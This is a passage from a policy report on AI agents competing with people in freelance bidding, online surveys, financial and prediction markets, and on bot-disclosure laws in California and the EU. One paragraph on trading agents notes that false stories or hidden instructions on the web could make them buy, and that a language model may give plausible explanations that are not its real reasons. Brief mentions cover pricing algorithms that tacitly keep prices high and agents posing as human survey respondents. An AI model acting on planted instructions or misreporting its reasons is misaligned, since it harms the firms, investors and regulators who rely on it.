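A milder version of this happened on Freelancer.com. In Galdin and Silbert's sample of small coding jobs, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT's release to 63 afterwards. Using clicks and the order of applications on the page, they estimate that the number each client considered rose from about 12 to 17, while the share of applications considered fell from roughly 42% to 28%. Freelancer.com ranks applications mainly by the freelancer's reputation and past performance, so clients don't choose at random as they do in the example.

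Freelancer.com's own AI writer produced only 14% of the later applications, or about nine of the 63. Without those, clients would still have received 54, nearly twice as many as before. People presumably wrote some of the others with ChatGPT or similar tools, which the economists couldn't detect, and some of the increase may have been unrelated to AI. A label on the platform's own tool would therefore have done little to reduce crowding.

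A client could have an AI agent read all 200 proposals, but the agent would still have to choose between them, and it may no longer be able to tell much from a proposal about the person who sent it.

### Why a free proposal reveals so little

A proposal can be useful to a client because of the effort it takes to write. Suppose a well-tailored proposal adds $3 to a freelancer's expected earnings. An able programmer, who quickly sees what the job involves, can write one in $1 worth of time, but a weaker programmer needs $5 worth. Only the able programmer gains by writing one, so the client can take a tailored proposal as a sign of ability. Economists call evidence that works this way a signal, and Michael Spence published the classic account of it in 1973. Once a chatbot can write a tailored proposal for nothing, both programmers send one and the client can't tell them apart by their proposals.

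Galdin and Silbert tested whether proposals had worked this way on Freelancer.com. Their data covered about 61,000 fixed-price coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications from 212,000 freelancers, between January 2021 and July 2024. They measured effort by the time between opening the job description and applying. They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, and gave no credit for tailoring if the freelancer had copied almost all of the text from another of their own proposals.

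Before ChatGPT, proposals seemed to work as signals. A one-standard-deviation improvement in a proposal's score raised a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by about $26. Freelancers who spent longer on an application usually wrote a better-tailored proposal and were more likely to earn a five-star rating if hired. They spent only about a minute and a half on average, so AI didn't have to save them much time to change the market.

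By 2024 the same improvement was worth only about $15, although scores varied more than before. A high score no longer predicted a five-star rating. Proposals written with Freelancer.com's AI writer scored more than twice the earlier average. Among these, the proposals freelancers spent the longest on tended to score lower. Effort still predicted good work almost as well as it did before ChatGPT, but clients could no longer infer effort from the proposal.

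To estimate how this affects hiring, the economists modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated it with proposals that revealed nothing, so clients could use only price, reputation and other visible details. Clients hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Freelancers were 4% worse off overall, even after counting the time they no longer spent writing proposals. Clients did slightly better, because lower prices more than made up for weaker work.

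The most able freelancers lost out partly because they tended to need higher pay, which put them at a disadvantage when clients chose by price. Their profiles didn't help much either, because reputation, country and other visible details explained only about 3% of the differences in estimated ability.

These results come from a simulation, so they don't measure how much real freelancers have lost to AI. Real clients in 2024 still gave proposals some weight, which suggests a smaller loss than in the simulation. The average winning bid fell from $113 to $108, close to the simulated drop in wages, but other changes in the market could explain that. The simulation also leaves out any effect of AI on the work itself. AI agents can now do many small coding jobs from start to finish, which could affect freelancers' earnings far more than the loss of proposals as a useful signal.

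If AI-written proposals were reliably labelled, clients could again treat an unlabelled, well-tailored proposal as some evidence of effort. But the more clients trusted unlabelled proposals, the more a freelancer would gain by secretly using a chatbot.

### Bidding fees and limits

A platform that charges for each bid can reduce crowding without having to identify AI bidders. Suppose a job pays $100, an agent can do it for almost nothing, and all bidders are equally likely to win. With 200 bidders, a bid is worth about $0.50 to the agent's operator. If the platform charges $5 per bid, the operator loses money on average once there are more than 20 bidders.

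The fee may drive away people before it drives away agents. A person who values the time needed for the job at $70 gains only $30 by winning, so a $5 bid isn't worthwhile with more than six bidders. This problem arises when AI does the work as well as the bidding. If AI only writes the proposals and people do the jobs, operators have about as much to gain as other bidders, so the fee affects both groups more equally.

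A fee also can't replace the lost signal of a freelancer's ability. Writing a good proposal used to take able freelancers less effort than it took others, but everyone pays the same $5.

Upwork already charges for proposals through tokens called Connects. Under its scheme for outside agents, a proposal uses up Connects even if the user rejects the agent's draft, according to ConductAtlas' *Upwork Privacy Policy*. This gives users a reason to stop their agents from drafting proposals for unsuitable jobs. But fees become a heavier burden for everyone as competition grows. In Galdin and Silbert's data, an application's chance of success fell to 45% of its earlier level after ChatGPT, so a freelancer had to send about 2.2 times as many applications to win one job and, at a fixed fee per bid, would pay about 2.2 times as much.

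Freelancer.com gives free accounts eight bids a month and paying members more, according to Terms.law. A limit makes freelancers choose jobs more carefully, and unlike a flat fee, it doesn't favour whoever makes the most profit per job. Like a ticket draw, though, it fails if one person can run many accounts unnoticed. Freelancer.com's *User Agreement* (2025) also requires freelancers to keep a minimum balance in their accounts before they bid. The company does this to secure fees it may be owed, but the requirement should also make running many accounts more expensive.

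Nobody appears to have published a test of whether fees or limits reduce AI bidding on these sites. A platform could run one by randomly varying the fee across similar jobs and recording how many proposals arrive, who sends them and how well the hired freelancers do.

Upwork is also testing an alternative to open bidding. In Upwork Now, a pilot that began in July 2026, its AI can invite freelancers to a client's job (ConductAtlas, 2026). Agents can't flood a client with proposals if only invited freelancers can respond. But Upwork then has to find the right people itself, which may be difficult if their profiles show as little about ability as those on Freelancer.com. Galdin and Silbert suggest more short trial hires, which would let clients judge freelancers by their work.

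### Surveys that need human answers

On research platforms such as Prolific, researchers pay for people's own answers. Suppose a political scientist surveys 1,000 people about a policy that half the public supports. If 100 of the respondents are AI agents and all of them say yes, the survey finds 55% support, and the researcher has paid for 100 answers that made the result less accurate.

Prolific therefore forbids participants to use AI unless the researcher asks for it. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older site for small paid tasks, had a similar rule. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* explained that if a bot completes a task, "then it's not human intelligence". A label would help the researcher, who could discard the answer, but the operator of an honestly labelled agent would earn nothing.

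HackerOne can judge a bug report by its quality, but survey researchers can't use quality in the same way. When Andrew Gordon of Prolific and his colleagues ran three AI chatbots through a survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly all measures of quality, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* An AI agent can therefore pass attention checks that catch inattentive people.

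Gordon's team also looked for agents among 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports that they flagged 11–16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% anywhere else. The flagged respondents' answers were mostly poor and looked more like the output of older scripts than of modern AI. Differences in quality between human respondents on different platforms were a much bigger problem than agents.

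Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector, so it has an interest in the result. In an earlier test, the detector had correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. But that test used only five AI systems, and an operator who wants to avoid detection may build something different. Retraction Watch quotes the political scientist Sean Westwood's objection that outsiders can't check the findings because Prolific hasn't given them access to the detector.

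*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher numbers. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed AI-detection tests, depending on which of seven platforms they came from, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The two teams used different tests, and Gordon's recruited people with high approval ratings, which may explain part of the gap, but researchers can't yet assume that agents are rare on every platform.

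Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026. Amazon said only that it had made the decision "following an assessment" and didn't mention AI, according to SentiSense's *Amazon is shutting Mechanical Turk on September 30 after 21 years*.

Prolific controls entry much more strictly than the freelance sites control bidding. According to its *Methodological justification pack*, Prolific invites 13% of the people on its waiting list, and 55% of those pass its checks, so about 7% of applicants get in. The checks, which include an identity document and a live video selfie, can show that a real person opened an account, but that person could still have an agent answer the surveys.

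Since 31 March 2026, Prolific has also offered researchers double their money back, as credit, for each AI agent its in-survey checks find. Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* excludes suspected agents that those checks don't flag. Prolific advises against using the checks in studies where participants need assistive technology, because the checks may flag those participants as bots.

People who get help from AI are a separate problem. Nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used language models in some of their survey work, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Some may only want to improve their English, but even this can change an answer in a study of how people express themselves. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Illinois registered a trial, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, planned for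 2026, to test whether pay and bonuses affect how often people use AI in surveys.

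## Trading venues: labels for regulators and separate trading for small investors

Unlike survey platforms, which try to keep AI agents out, financial markets have allowed automated traders for decades. People on trading floors and at desks handled most trades in the 1990s and early 2000s, as Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill recount in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (2021). Nearly all of this trading is now electronic, and on the whole it costs investors less than it used to.

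Someone who buys a share on an exchange normally never learns whether the seller was a person or a program. In the EU, though, the exchange and the regulator can find out.

### Codes for people and algorithms

The EU's main law on trading venues, MiFID II, has applied since January 2018. Article 48 requires exchanges to be able to identify algorithmic orders, the algorithms that created them and the people who initiated them. The firms that send the orders must flag them. Regulators can ask for this information, but the article doesn't require anyone to share it with other traders.

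The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017) sets out what venues must record. One field identifies the person or algorithm within the trading firm that made the investment decision, and another identifies the person or algorithm that executed the order. People are identified by a national identity number and algorithms by a code of up to 50 characters. If a manager decides to buy 50,000 shares and has an algorithm buy them in small batches, the decision field contains the manager's number and the execution field contains the algorithm's code. If several people and algorithms work on the execution, the firm chooses the one with primary responsibility.

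Labelling each order captures mixed work better than Hack The Box's labels, which applied to whole accounts. It still depends on firms to classify their own orders correctly.

The records are meant to help regulators detect market abuse. If an algorithm repeatedly places large orders to move the price and cancels them before anyone can trade, a regulator can pull up every order marked with its code and see the pattern. Venues also record which client each order was for, so a regulator can follow someone who spreads suspicious orders across several brokers.

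Showing the codes to everyone would hurt some honest traders. If the manager's algorithm buys 500 shares at a time, it needs 100 trades to buy 50,000. Rivals who saw the same code on the first 20 trades could guess that more buying was coming and raise their prices. If they added 2p a share, the remaining 40,000 shares would cost an extra £800. Disney hid its name from landowners when it was buying land in Florida for much the same reason.

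ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, treats trading as algorithmic if software determines any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026). Software that only chooses which venue to send the order to doesn't count. A program that only alerts a trader to a cheap share isn't engaged in algorithmic trading either, provided the trader does the rest without an algorithm. But if the program also picks the quantity, the trade is algorithmic even if a person must approve it.

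The briefing isn't binding, but its test is easier to apply than most programming contests' rules on AI, because nobody has to judge how much the human contributed. As a result, the label covers nearly everyone. ESMA says that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. A regulator therefore learns little from knowing that an order is algorithmic, and much more from the code showing which algorithm sent it.

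### Testing and shut-off controls

MiFID II also regulates how trading algorithms behave. Article 17 (in *Title II Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*) requires a firm to tell regulators if it uses algorithmic trading, and regulators can demand a description of its strategies, limits and tests.

The more detailed rules that begin with *Chapter I General Organisational Requirements* require firms to test an algorithm away from the live market before they use it. Firms must limit the number and value of its orders, and automatically block orders with extreme prices or sizes. If an algorithm repeats a strategy more than a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated staff member turns it back on. Staff must watch the trading in real time. Firms must also check every year that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages from the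 previous six months.

Firms need a "kill functionality" that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every venue. To use it selectively, they must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order. Exchanges must be able to halt trading after a sharp price movement and slow the flow of orders if their systems are close to capacity.

A crash in Nordic share prices in May 2022 shows why labelling orders isn't enough. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of the order, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of the rest before the trader cancelled it. A label could have helped investigators, but only a limit or a shut-off could have reduced the damage.

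After the crash, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' controls. The 2026 briefing distinguishes "soft blocks", warnings that a trader may override, from "hard blocks", which a trader must not be able to override alone. ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks and considers hard blocks mandatory.

The EU may soon reorganise these rules. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving the requirements for exchanges from MiFID II, a directive that each country writes into its own law, to a regulation that applies directly. Some governments supported the move and others feared legal uncertainty and extra costs, according to the Council of the EU's *Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026). Regulators are also starting to share more order data across borders. A&O Shearman's *EC proposes MAR amendments on market manipulation indicators* gives deadlines of June 2026 for shares and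 June 2028 for bonds and futures.

In July 2026, ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* recommended that firms report each transaction only once, in place of today's overlapping reports. Transaction reports identify people and algorithms the same way order records do. ESMA wants to keep the data that regulators use but will choose the fields later, so it hasn't yet said whether the codes that identify algorithms will stay in the reports.

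### The race to a stale quote

Many of the fastest algorithms compete to react first to public information. Suppose a share trades on two exchanges. On one, a market maker (a firm that constantly offers both to buy and to sell) is offering 1,000 shares at £10.00. The price on the other exchange then jumps, and buyers there bid £10.03. The market maker's offer is now out of date, or "stale". Anyone who buys the 1,000 shares at £10.00 and sells them at £10.03 makes £30 at the market maker's expense.

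The market maker sees the jump too and tries to cancel the offer. If it is racing four other firms and all five are equally fast, it has a one in five chance of cancelling in time, so its average loss is 0.8 × £30 = £24. If this happens once for every 20 ordinary trades of 1,000 shares, the market maker needs an extra £1.20 from each of those trades to break even. Ordinary investors pay this through slightly worse prices, even though they take no part in the race.

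Economists call this kind of trading latency arbitrage. It is hard to measure because ordinary market data leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel, so researchers can't see who tried and was too slow. Aquilina and colleagues used the London Stock Exchange's record of every message to and from traders, which includes these failed attempts. They analysed about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in autumn 2015, covering the 350 largest listed companies.

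Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived after the loser's but was processed first because of small random delays inside the exchange's system. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these shares.

The average race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money in about a fifth of them. But the total came to around £60 million a year in the UK. The economists estimated about $5 billion a year for share trading worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they defined a race. The worldwide figure is much less certain because the economists assumed that other markets resemble London.

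These races involved very little competition between people and machines. Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses. The same six made about 80% of the trades against stale quotes but had posted only 42% of those quotes, so money tended to flow to them from other firms. Labelling the orders as automated wouldn't have helped anyone, because no person could read a label in 10 millionths of a second and the losers already knew they were racing machines.

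Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the races cost other traders roughly 0.5 basis points, or about 50p on a £10,000 trade. They thought households needn't worry about this when saving for retirement. But the effective spread, a standard measure of what traders pay to trade immediately, was only just over three basis points, so eliminating the races would make trading about 17% cheaper by that measure. That matters a good deal to a pension fund. The data are from 2015, so the amounts may have changed since.

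### Delays and batch auctions

An exchange can reduce the advantage of speed without identifying which traders are bots. The US exchange IEX sends all incoming orders through a long coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. *A NYSE Speed Bump You Weren't Aware Of* compares this to a thousandth of the time it takes to blink. Prices from other exchanges reach IEX without the delay. IEX quotes its chief operating officer as saying that an exchange "should be faster than your fastest participant".

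The delay protects "pegged" orders, whose prices follow the rest of the market. Suppose the best prices elsewhere are $9.98 to buy and $10.00 to sell, and someone on IEX has a pegged order to sell at the midpoint, $9.99. The prices elsewhere jump to $10.03 and $10.05. A fast trader sends an order to buy at $9.99, but while it travels through the coil, IEX moves the pegged order to the new midpoint, $10.04, so the trader cannot buy at the old price.

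If the seller had instead offered the shares at a fixed $10.00, IEX wouldn't change the price. The seller could try to cancel, but the cancellation would go through the coil too, leaving the race much as it was. An SEC order in the Federal Register confirmed in 2020 that the delay by itself gave no protection to fixed-price orders. (The SEC is the main US markets regulator.)

Some traders also predict price changes a few thousandths of a second in advance, and a delay long enough to stop them would be impractical. IEX (2017) built its own prediction model. The exchange uses it to protect waiting orders from some of its customers' algorithms when the model predicts that the price will move against those orders.

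The SEC's approval order describes IEX's plan for a similar delay on an options exchange, with an optional feature to protect market makers' stale quotes. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged the approval in court. Its lawyer argued that the rule "discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026).

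Citadel's complaint has some force, because only registered market makers can use the feature. The exchange treats traders differently according to their role, though not according to whether they are human. In May 2026 an appeals court upheld the SEC's approval. It found substantial evidence that latency arbitrage harms the options market and that IEX's design targets the problem accurately (Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange*, 2026). The ruling cleared IEX to open the exchange later in the year (Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue*, 2026).

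Frequent batch auctions are a more thorough remedy. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, so one firm always comes first, even if several respond to the same news at almost the same moment. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them at a single price.

In the earlier example, the market maker could cancel its £10.00 offer at any time before the batch closed. A rival that was ten millionths of a second faster would benefit only if the price jumped so late that the rival's order could reach the batch in time but the market maker's cancellation could not. That window would last ten millionths of a second, so with a tenth of a second between auctions, about one jump in 10,000 would fall within it. Even then, the four rivals would have to outbid each other for the shares in the same batch, which would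 push the price towards £10.03 and leave little profit for any of them.

A person wouldn't notice a wait of a tenth of a second, but a firm that wants to buy on one exchange and immediately sell on another takes a risk if either exchange makes it wait. Exchanges also sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers near their own, so they could lose income if speed mattered less. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds for years before switching to continuous trading in March 2020.

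### Keeping small investors' orders apart

Small investors in the United States already trade largely apart from professionals. Their brokers mostly send orders to trading firms called wholesalers, such as Citadel Securities, instead of to an exchange. The SEC estimated in 2022 that six wholesalers received more than 90% of individual investors' orders to buy or sell shares at the current price. Wholesalers want these orders, and often pay brokers for them, because small investors rarely know something that the rest of the market doesn't.

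This can get small investors a better price but make trading more expensive for everyone else. A 1985 model by the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom shows why. Suppose an asset is equally likely to turn out to be worth 0 or 1. Informed traders already know which, so they buy if it is worth 1 and sell if it is worth 0. Uninformed traders buy or sell at random. The market maker can't tell the two groups apart, and competition forces it to set prices at which it breaks even.

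Let μ be the informed share of traders. If the asset is worth 1, all the informed traders and half of the others buy, so the chance that the next trader buys is

μ + (1 − μ)/2 = (1 + μ)/2.

If the asset is worth 0, only half of the uninformed traders buy, and the chance is (1 − μ)/2. The two values were equally likely to begin with, so after seeing someone buy, the market maker should believe that the asset is worth 1 with probability

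[(1 + μ)/2] / [(1 + μ)/2 + (1 − μ)/2] = (1 + μ)/2.

That is also the asset's expected value, so the market maker breaks even when it sells at that price. By the same reasoning, it buys at (1 − μ)/2. The spread, the difference between these prices, is μ.

With 20 informed and 80 uninformed traders, the market maker sells at 0.60 and buys at 0.40, a spread of 0.20. If 40 of the uninformed traders leave for a separate venue, 20 of the remaining 60 traders are informed, so the spread rises to 20/60, or about 0.33. The separate venue's spread is zero if no informed traders can enter and competition there is perfect.

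| Average result per trade | Everyone together | 40 uninformed traders leave |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed traders who leave | −0.10 | 0 |
| Uninformed traders who stay | −0.10 | −0.17 |
| Informed traders | +0.40 | +0.33 |

If everyone trades once, the 40 who leave save 4.00 in total. About 2.67 of this comes from the 40 uninformed traders who stay, and about 1.33 comes from informed traders. A pension fund that trades on the exchange could easily be among those who pay more.

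Small investors who leave the exchange may not get the full benefit. A wholesaler that charged a spread of 0.30 could truthfully advertise a better deal than the exchange's 0.33, even though its customers paid only 0.20 when everyone traded together. Small investors' gains therefore depend on how hard wholesalers compete for their orders. The model is very simple, and in a real market some of the traders who stay on the exchange would probably trade less as the spread widened.

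Governments disagree about this. The EU has banned brokers from taking payment for forwarding small investors' orders, and the last national exemptions ended on 30 June 2026. In the United States, the SEC proposed in 2022 requiring many of these orders to go first to auctions open to other traders, but withdrew the plan in 2025.

The model distinguishes traders by whether they are informed, not by whether they are people or programs. An index fund's algorithm that buys shares because customers have deposited money is automated but uninformed, while a person trading on a stolen company report is informed. Separating bots from people would therefore be a crude way to protect uninformed traders, because it would put the index fund in the wrong group.

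### Bots in prediction markets

Ordinary users are less separated from bots on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet on elections, sports and other events. A contract typically pays $1 if something happens and nothing if it doesn't, like the asset in the model. Small bettors and professional trading software usually trade in the same order book.

Software can profit from inconsistent prices. If exactly one of three candidates must win and their contracts cost 50, 30 and 17 cents, someone who buys all three pays 97 cents and is certain to receive $1. Oriol Saguillo and colleagues estimated in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) that traders made about $40 million from gaps like these on Polymarket in the year to April 2025. Polymarket's trades are public, but they aren't labelled to show whether a bot made them. But anyone who watches thousands of contracts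 for gaps of a few cents is very probably using software.

In the trades behind that $40 million, anyone who sold a contract too cheaply lost money, but later users may have got more accurate prices because the gap closed. *Makers and Takers* (2025), a study of Kalshi by Constantin Bürgi and colleagues, found that people who accepted a price already on offer did considerably worse on average than those who posted the prices. Bots can do either, so this doesn't measure how much people lose to them. It does suggest that impatient users pay for trading immediately, whether the other side is a person or a bot.

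Stale quotes are a serious problem during live sport. A fan who has offered to sell a team's contract at 50 cents may still be watching a delayed broadcast when a bot learns that the team has scored. Polymarket's rules for sports have included a delay of a few seconds on orders that would trade immediately, which gives people who posted prices time to cancel. The rule protects the fan's fixed-price offer better than IEX's coil would, because it doesn't delay cancellations, but it doesn't help a fan whose broadcast is half a minute behind.

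In January 2026 Polymarket also began charging a fee to traders who accept posted prices on its 15-minute cryptocurrency contracts, and passing the money to those who post the prices. Fast bots had been trading against out-of-date prices on these contracts. Like a delay, the fee works without identifying bots, but people who accept a price just to place a bet also pay it.

### When the trader is a language model

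A language model usually takes at least a large fraction of a second to respond, so it can't win races decided by ten millionths of a second. It is more likely to compete by reading news and company reports. If such agents turned ten of the 80 uninformed traders in the market model into informed ones, the spread would rise from 0.20 to 0.30, and the other 70 would lose 0.15 per trade instead of 0.10. If the agents knew nothing useful, their operators would lose money like any other uninformed trader. The effect on other traders therefore depends on how good the agents' information is.

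A firm in the EU that lets a language model choose prices or quantities is engaged in algorithmic trading and must follow the same rules as for any other algorithm. Some of these rules, such as those on testing, will be harder to follow. A language model may respond differently to the same news on different days, so passing a test once shows less than it would for a fixed formula. ESMA advises firms to consider new tests after they retrain a model or change supplier, and warns that many small updates can add up to a large untested change. A firm that rents its model from an AI company is still responsible for what the model does, but may not know about every update.

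ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. A language model can easily write a plausible explanation for a trade, but it may not give the real reason. A trading agent that reads the web also has a weakness that a formula that uses only prices lacks, since someone could publish a false story or hidden instructions to make it buy.

Many firms may use the same model. If 50 firms' agents read a headline the same way and all sell at once, the order records will contain each firm's own algorithm codes, but those codes don't have to show that the firms used the same model. Regulators could trace each order but might be slow to find the common cause. Pricing algorithms can also learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their operators.

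The order records could miss a small investor's AI agent. Suppose someone has an agent choose shares and place orders through an ordinary brokerage account. The European Commission's rules require venues to leave the decision field blank if no person or algorithm within the firm that submitted the order made the investment decision. The client field would identify the investor, and the execution field might contain the code of the broker's own algorithm, so a regulator would see no sign of the agent. Brokers could give agents a separate way to connect and mark the orders that arrive through it, much as Upwork labels proposals from the agents it has approved.

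## Laws that require bots to identify themselves

The EU's trading rules require algorithms to be labeled for exchanges and regulators. A few other laws are meant to let people know when they are dealing with a bot, or to keep bots from passing as members of the public. Lawmakers wrote these laws mostly with chatbots, spam and fake comments in mind, so it is often unclear whether they apply to software that competes with people without talking to them.

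### California's bot law

California's bot law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, took effect on 1 July 2019. It prohibits using a bot to communicate or interact with someone in California online only if the operator intends both to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity and to deceive them about the content of the communication. The operator must also be trying to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election.

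Suppose a mattress company runs a bot that poses as a customer on a forum and claims to have slept well on the mattress for a year. The law applies because the bot misleads readers about both its identity and the mattress in order to make a sale. If the bot poses as a customer but gives only the mattress's correct price and size, the company can argue that it did not deceive anyone about the content of the post.

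The company can also avoid liability under this law by disclosing that the bot is a bot. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with. It wouldn't make the invented year of sleep legal under California's separate false advertising law.

Under California's Business and Professions Code section 17940, an online account counts as a bot if it runs automatically and "substantially all" of what it does or posts is "not the result of a person". This covers simple scripts as well as AI agents. It probably leaves out a freelancer who pastes a chatbot's proposals into an otherwise ordinary account, although the law doesn't specify how much automation counts as "substantially all".

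The law also counts companies as persons. Under a literal reading, posts by a company's own bot might therefore be "the result of a person", which would exempt many of the sales bots the law was meant to cover. A court would probably reject that reading, but the wording is careless.

The law's ban applies to bots on any public-facing site or app, however small. Its threshold of 10 million unique monthly US visitors only defines an "online platform", a term that matters for an exemption. According to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019), the exemption protects web hosts and other service providers of these large platforms. A freelance site therefore has no duty under this law to find or label its users' bots.

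An early version of the bill would have required more of platforms. They would have had to let users report undisclosed bots, respond quickly and send regular reports to the state's Attorney General, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018). Public prosecutors enforce the final law. People can't sue under it, according to Perkins Coie, and the maximum fine is $2,500 per violation.

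### AB 410, a broader bill

AB 410, introduced in 2025 by state assembly member Lori Wilson, would have removed the conditions about intent, sales and votes. Anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously with another person would have had to make sure the bot disclosed in its first message that it was a bot. The bot would also have had to answer truthfully if the person asked, and not try to mislead them about its identity. The mattress company would have had to label its bot even if everything it posted about the mattress was true.

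AB 410 would have covered only bots that a reasonable person could mistake for a human. It also replaced "person" with "human being" in the definition of a bot, which would have fixed the problem with companies. Prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. An earlier draft applied whenever a bot "interacts" with someone, but the amended text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025), used the narrower word "communicates", which matters for bots that only play or bid.

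The Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025, and Microsoft supported it. On 29 August the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill, which stopped its progress. The committee's staff had warned that new lawsuits could impose unknown but potentially significant costs on the courts, although this may not have been why the committee held it. The two-year legislative session has since ended, so supporters would need a new bill. No later bill with the same general duty seems to have become law.

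### The free-speech objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that AB 410 would violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. It distinguished deceptive bots, which the existing law already targets, from bots in general. Some chatbots only repeat answers that a person wrote in advance, so a rule about what such a bot must disclose regulates that person's speech. EFF argued that more sophisticated chatbots also involve the rights of the people who program them, and that forcing every bot to identify itself serves no significant public interest.

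*AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives several arguments about whether free-speech rights cover AI output. The law professor Cass Sunstein argues that AI has no more right to free speech than a toaster does, but he accepts that restricting its output can violate people's rights. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a 2024 Supreme Court case that the link between software's output and human expression may weaken as the software makes more of the choices. A language model's developers don't write or choose its sentences, so its output is further from their own speech than a scripted answer is.

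These replies don't settle every case. Eugene Volokh and his co-authors point out that someone can carefully shape an AI's output to express their own views, and that courts would struggle to draw a line based on how much a person contributed. Amendments to AB 410 dealt with some of these cases by exempting bots with human oversight.

The committee's other argument, which doesn't depend on whether AI output is speech, is that US courts usually judge disclosure rules less strictly than limits on what people may say. A federal appeals court said in 2018 that courts "routinely" uphold disclosure rules. AB 410 would have let a bot discuss anything after disclosing that it was a bot. But the Constitution also restricts compelled speech, so a disclosure rule still needs a good enough reason.

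The objection is strongest for political messages that people mostly wrote themselves, since readers may dismiss a labelled message without considering it. It is much weaker for most competitions. A bot label hardly interferes with anything an operator wants to express by raising a bet or submitting a sorting program, and opponents have an obvious interest in knowing whether they face a bot.

### AI in public consultations

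People who comment on a proposed regulation are competing for officials' attention. In June 2025, a regional air-quality agency in Southern California received more than 20,000 emails opposing a plan to phase out gas appliances. The emails were generated on an AI-powered platform. The agency usually gets a handful of comments on a proposal. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't written to the agency. The agency's board rejected the plan, and insiders believed the emails had influenced the decision.

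California responded with SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records final votes of 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate. The law should take effect on 1 January 2027, along with most California laws signed in 2026.

SB 1159 excludes AI systems from the meaning of "person" and "member of the public" in state laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking, environmental review and coastal planning. It doesn't require an AI agent to label itself, because the agent has no right to take part. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency.

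People may still use AI, including AI agents, for their own participation, provided the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". This allows assisted entries and excludes autonomous ones, but it tests borderline cases by the amount submitted rather than by how much of the work a person did. Officials can count submissions more easily than they can judge whether someone contributed meaningfully to a letter.

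Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) reports that both groups asked how officials would know whether a comment came from AI without questioning the sender. Californians can comment at local meetings without giving their names, and they might lose that anonymity if they had to prove they were human. The First Amendment Coalition also feared that an agency could avoid a records request by declaring the requester an AI. Both groups thought agencies could already handle excessive requests by asking people to narrow them.

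Legislators added the permission to use AI after these objections, but it only partly answers them. A reporter who has an AI agent send the same records request to 400 agencies is doing legitimate research at a volume that few people would manage by hand. SB 1159 lets agencies check for AI with the disclosure tools that another California law requires from AI companies, but the committee describes those tools as covering images, audio and video, so they may be little help with written comments. The committee also noted that no agency was treating AI systems as people, so it wasn't entirely clear what the bill would change.

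### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The EU's disclosure rule is much broader than California's because it applies even when no one intends to deceive and no sale or vote is involved. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design their AI systems so that people know they are interacting with AI. A provider is a company or person that develops an AI system and offers it or puts it into use under their own name. An operator who uses someone else's agent isn't responsible for this disclosure, but one who builds an agent may count as its provider.

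This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed other parts of the Act but not this one, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The Omnibus did give providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2), which requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Fines for violating Article 50 can reach €15 million or, for a larger company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is more.

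The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets the article. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. The duty applies only to AI systems that their providers intend to interact directly with people. Interaction can be an exchange of "information or actions" without conversation, but it must be responsive.

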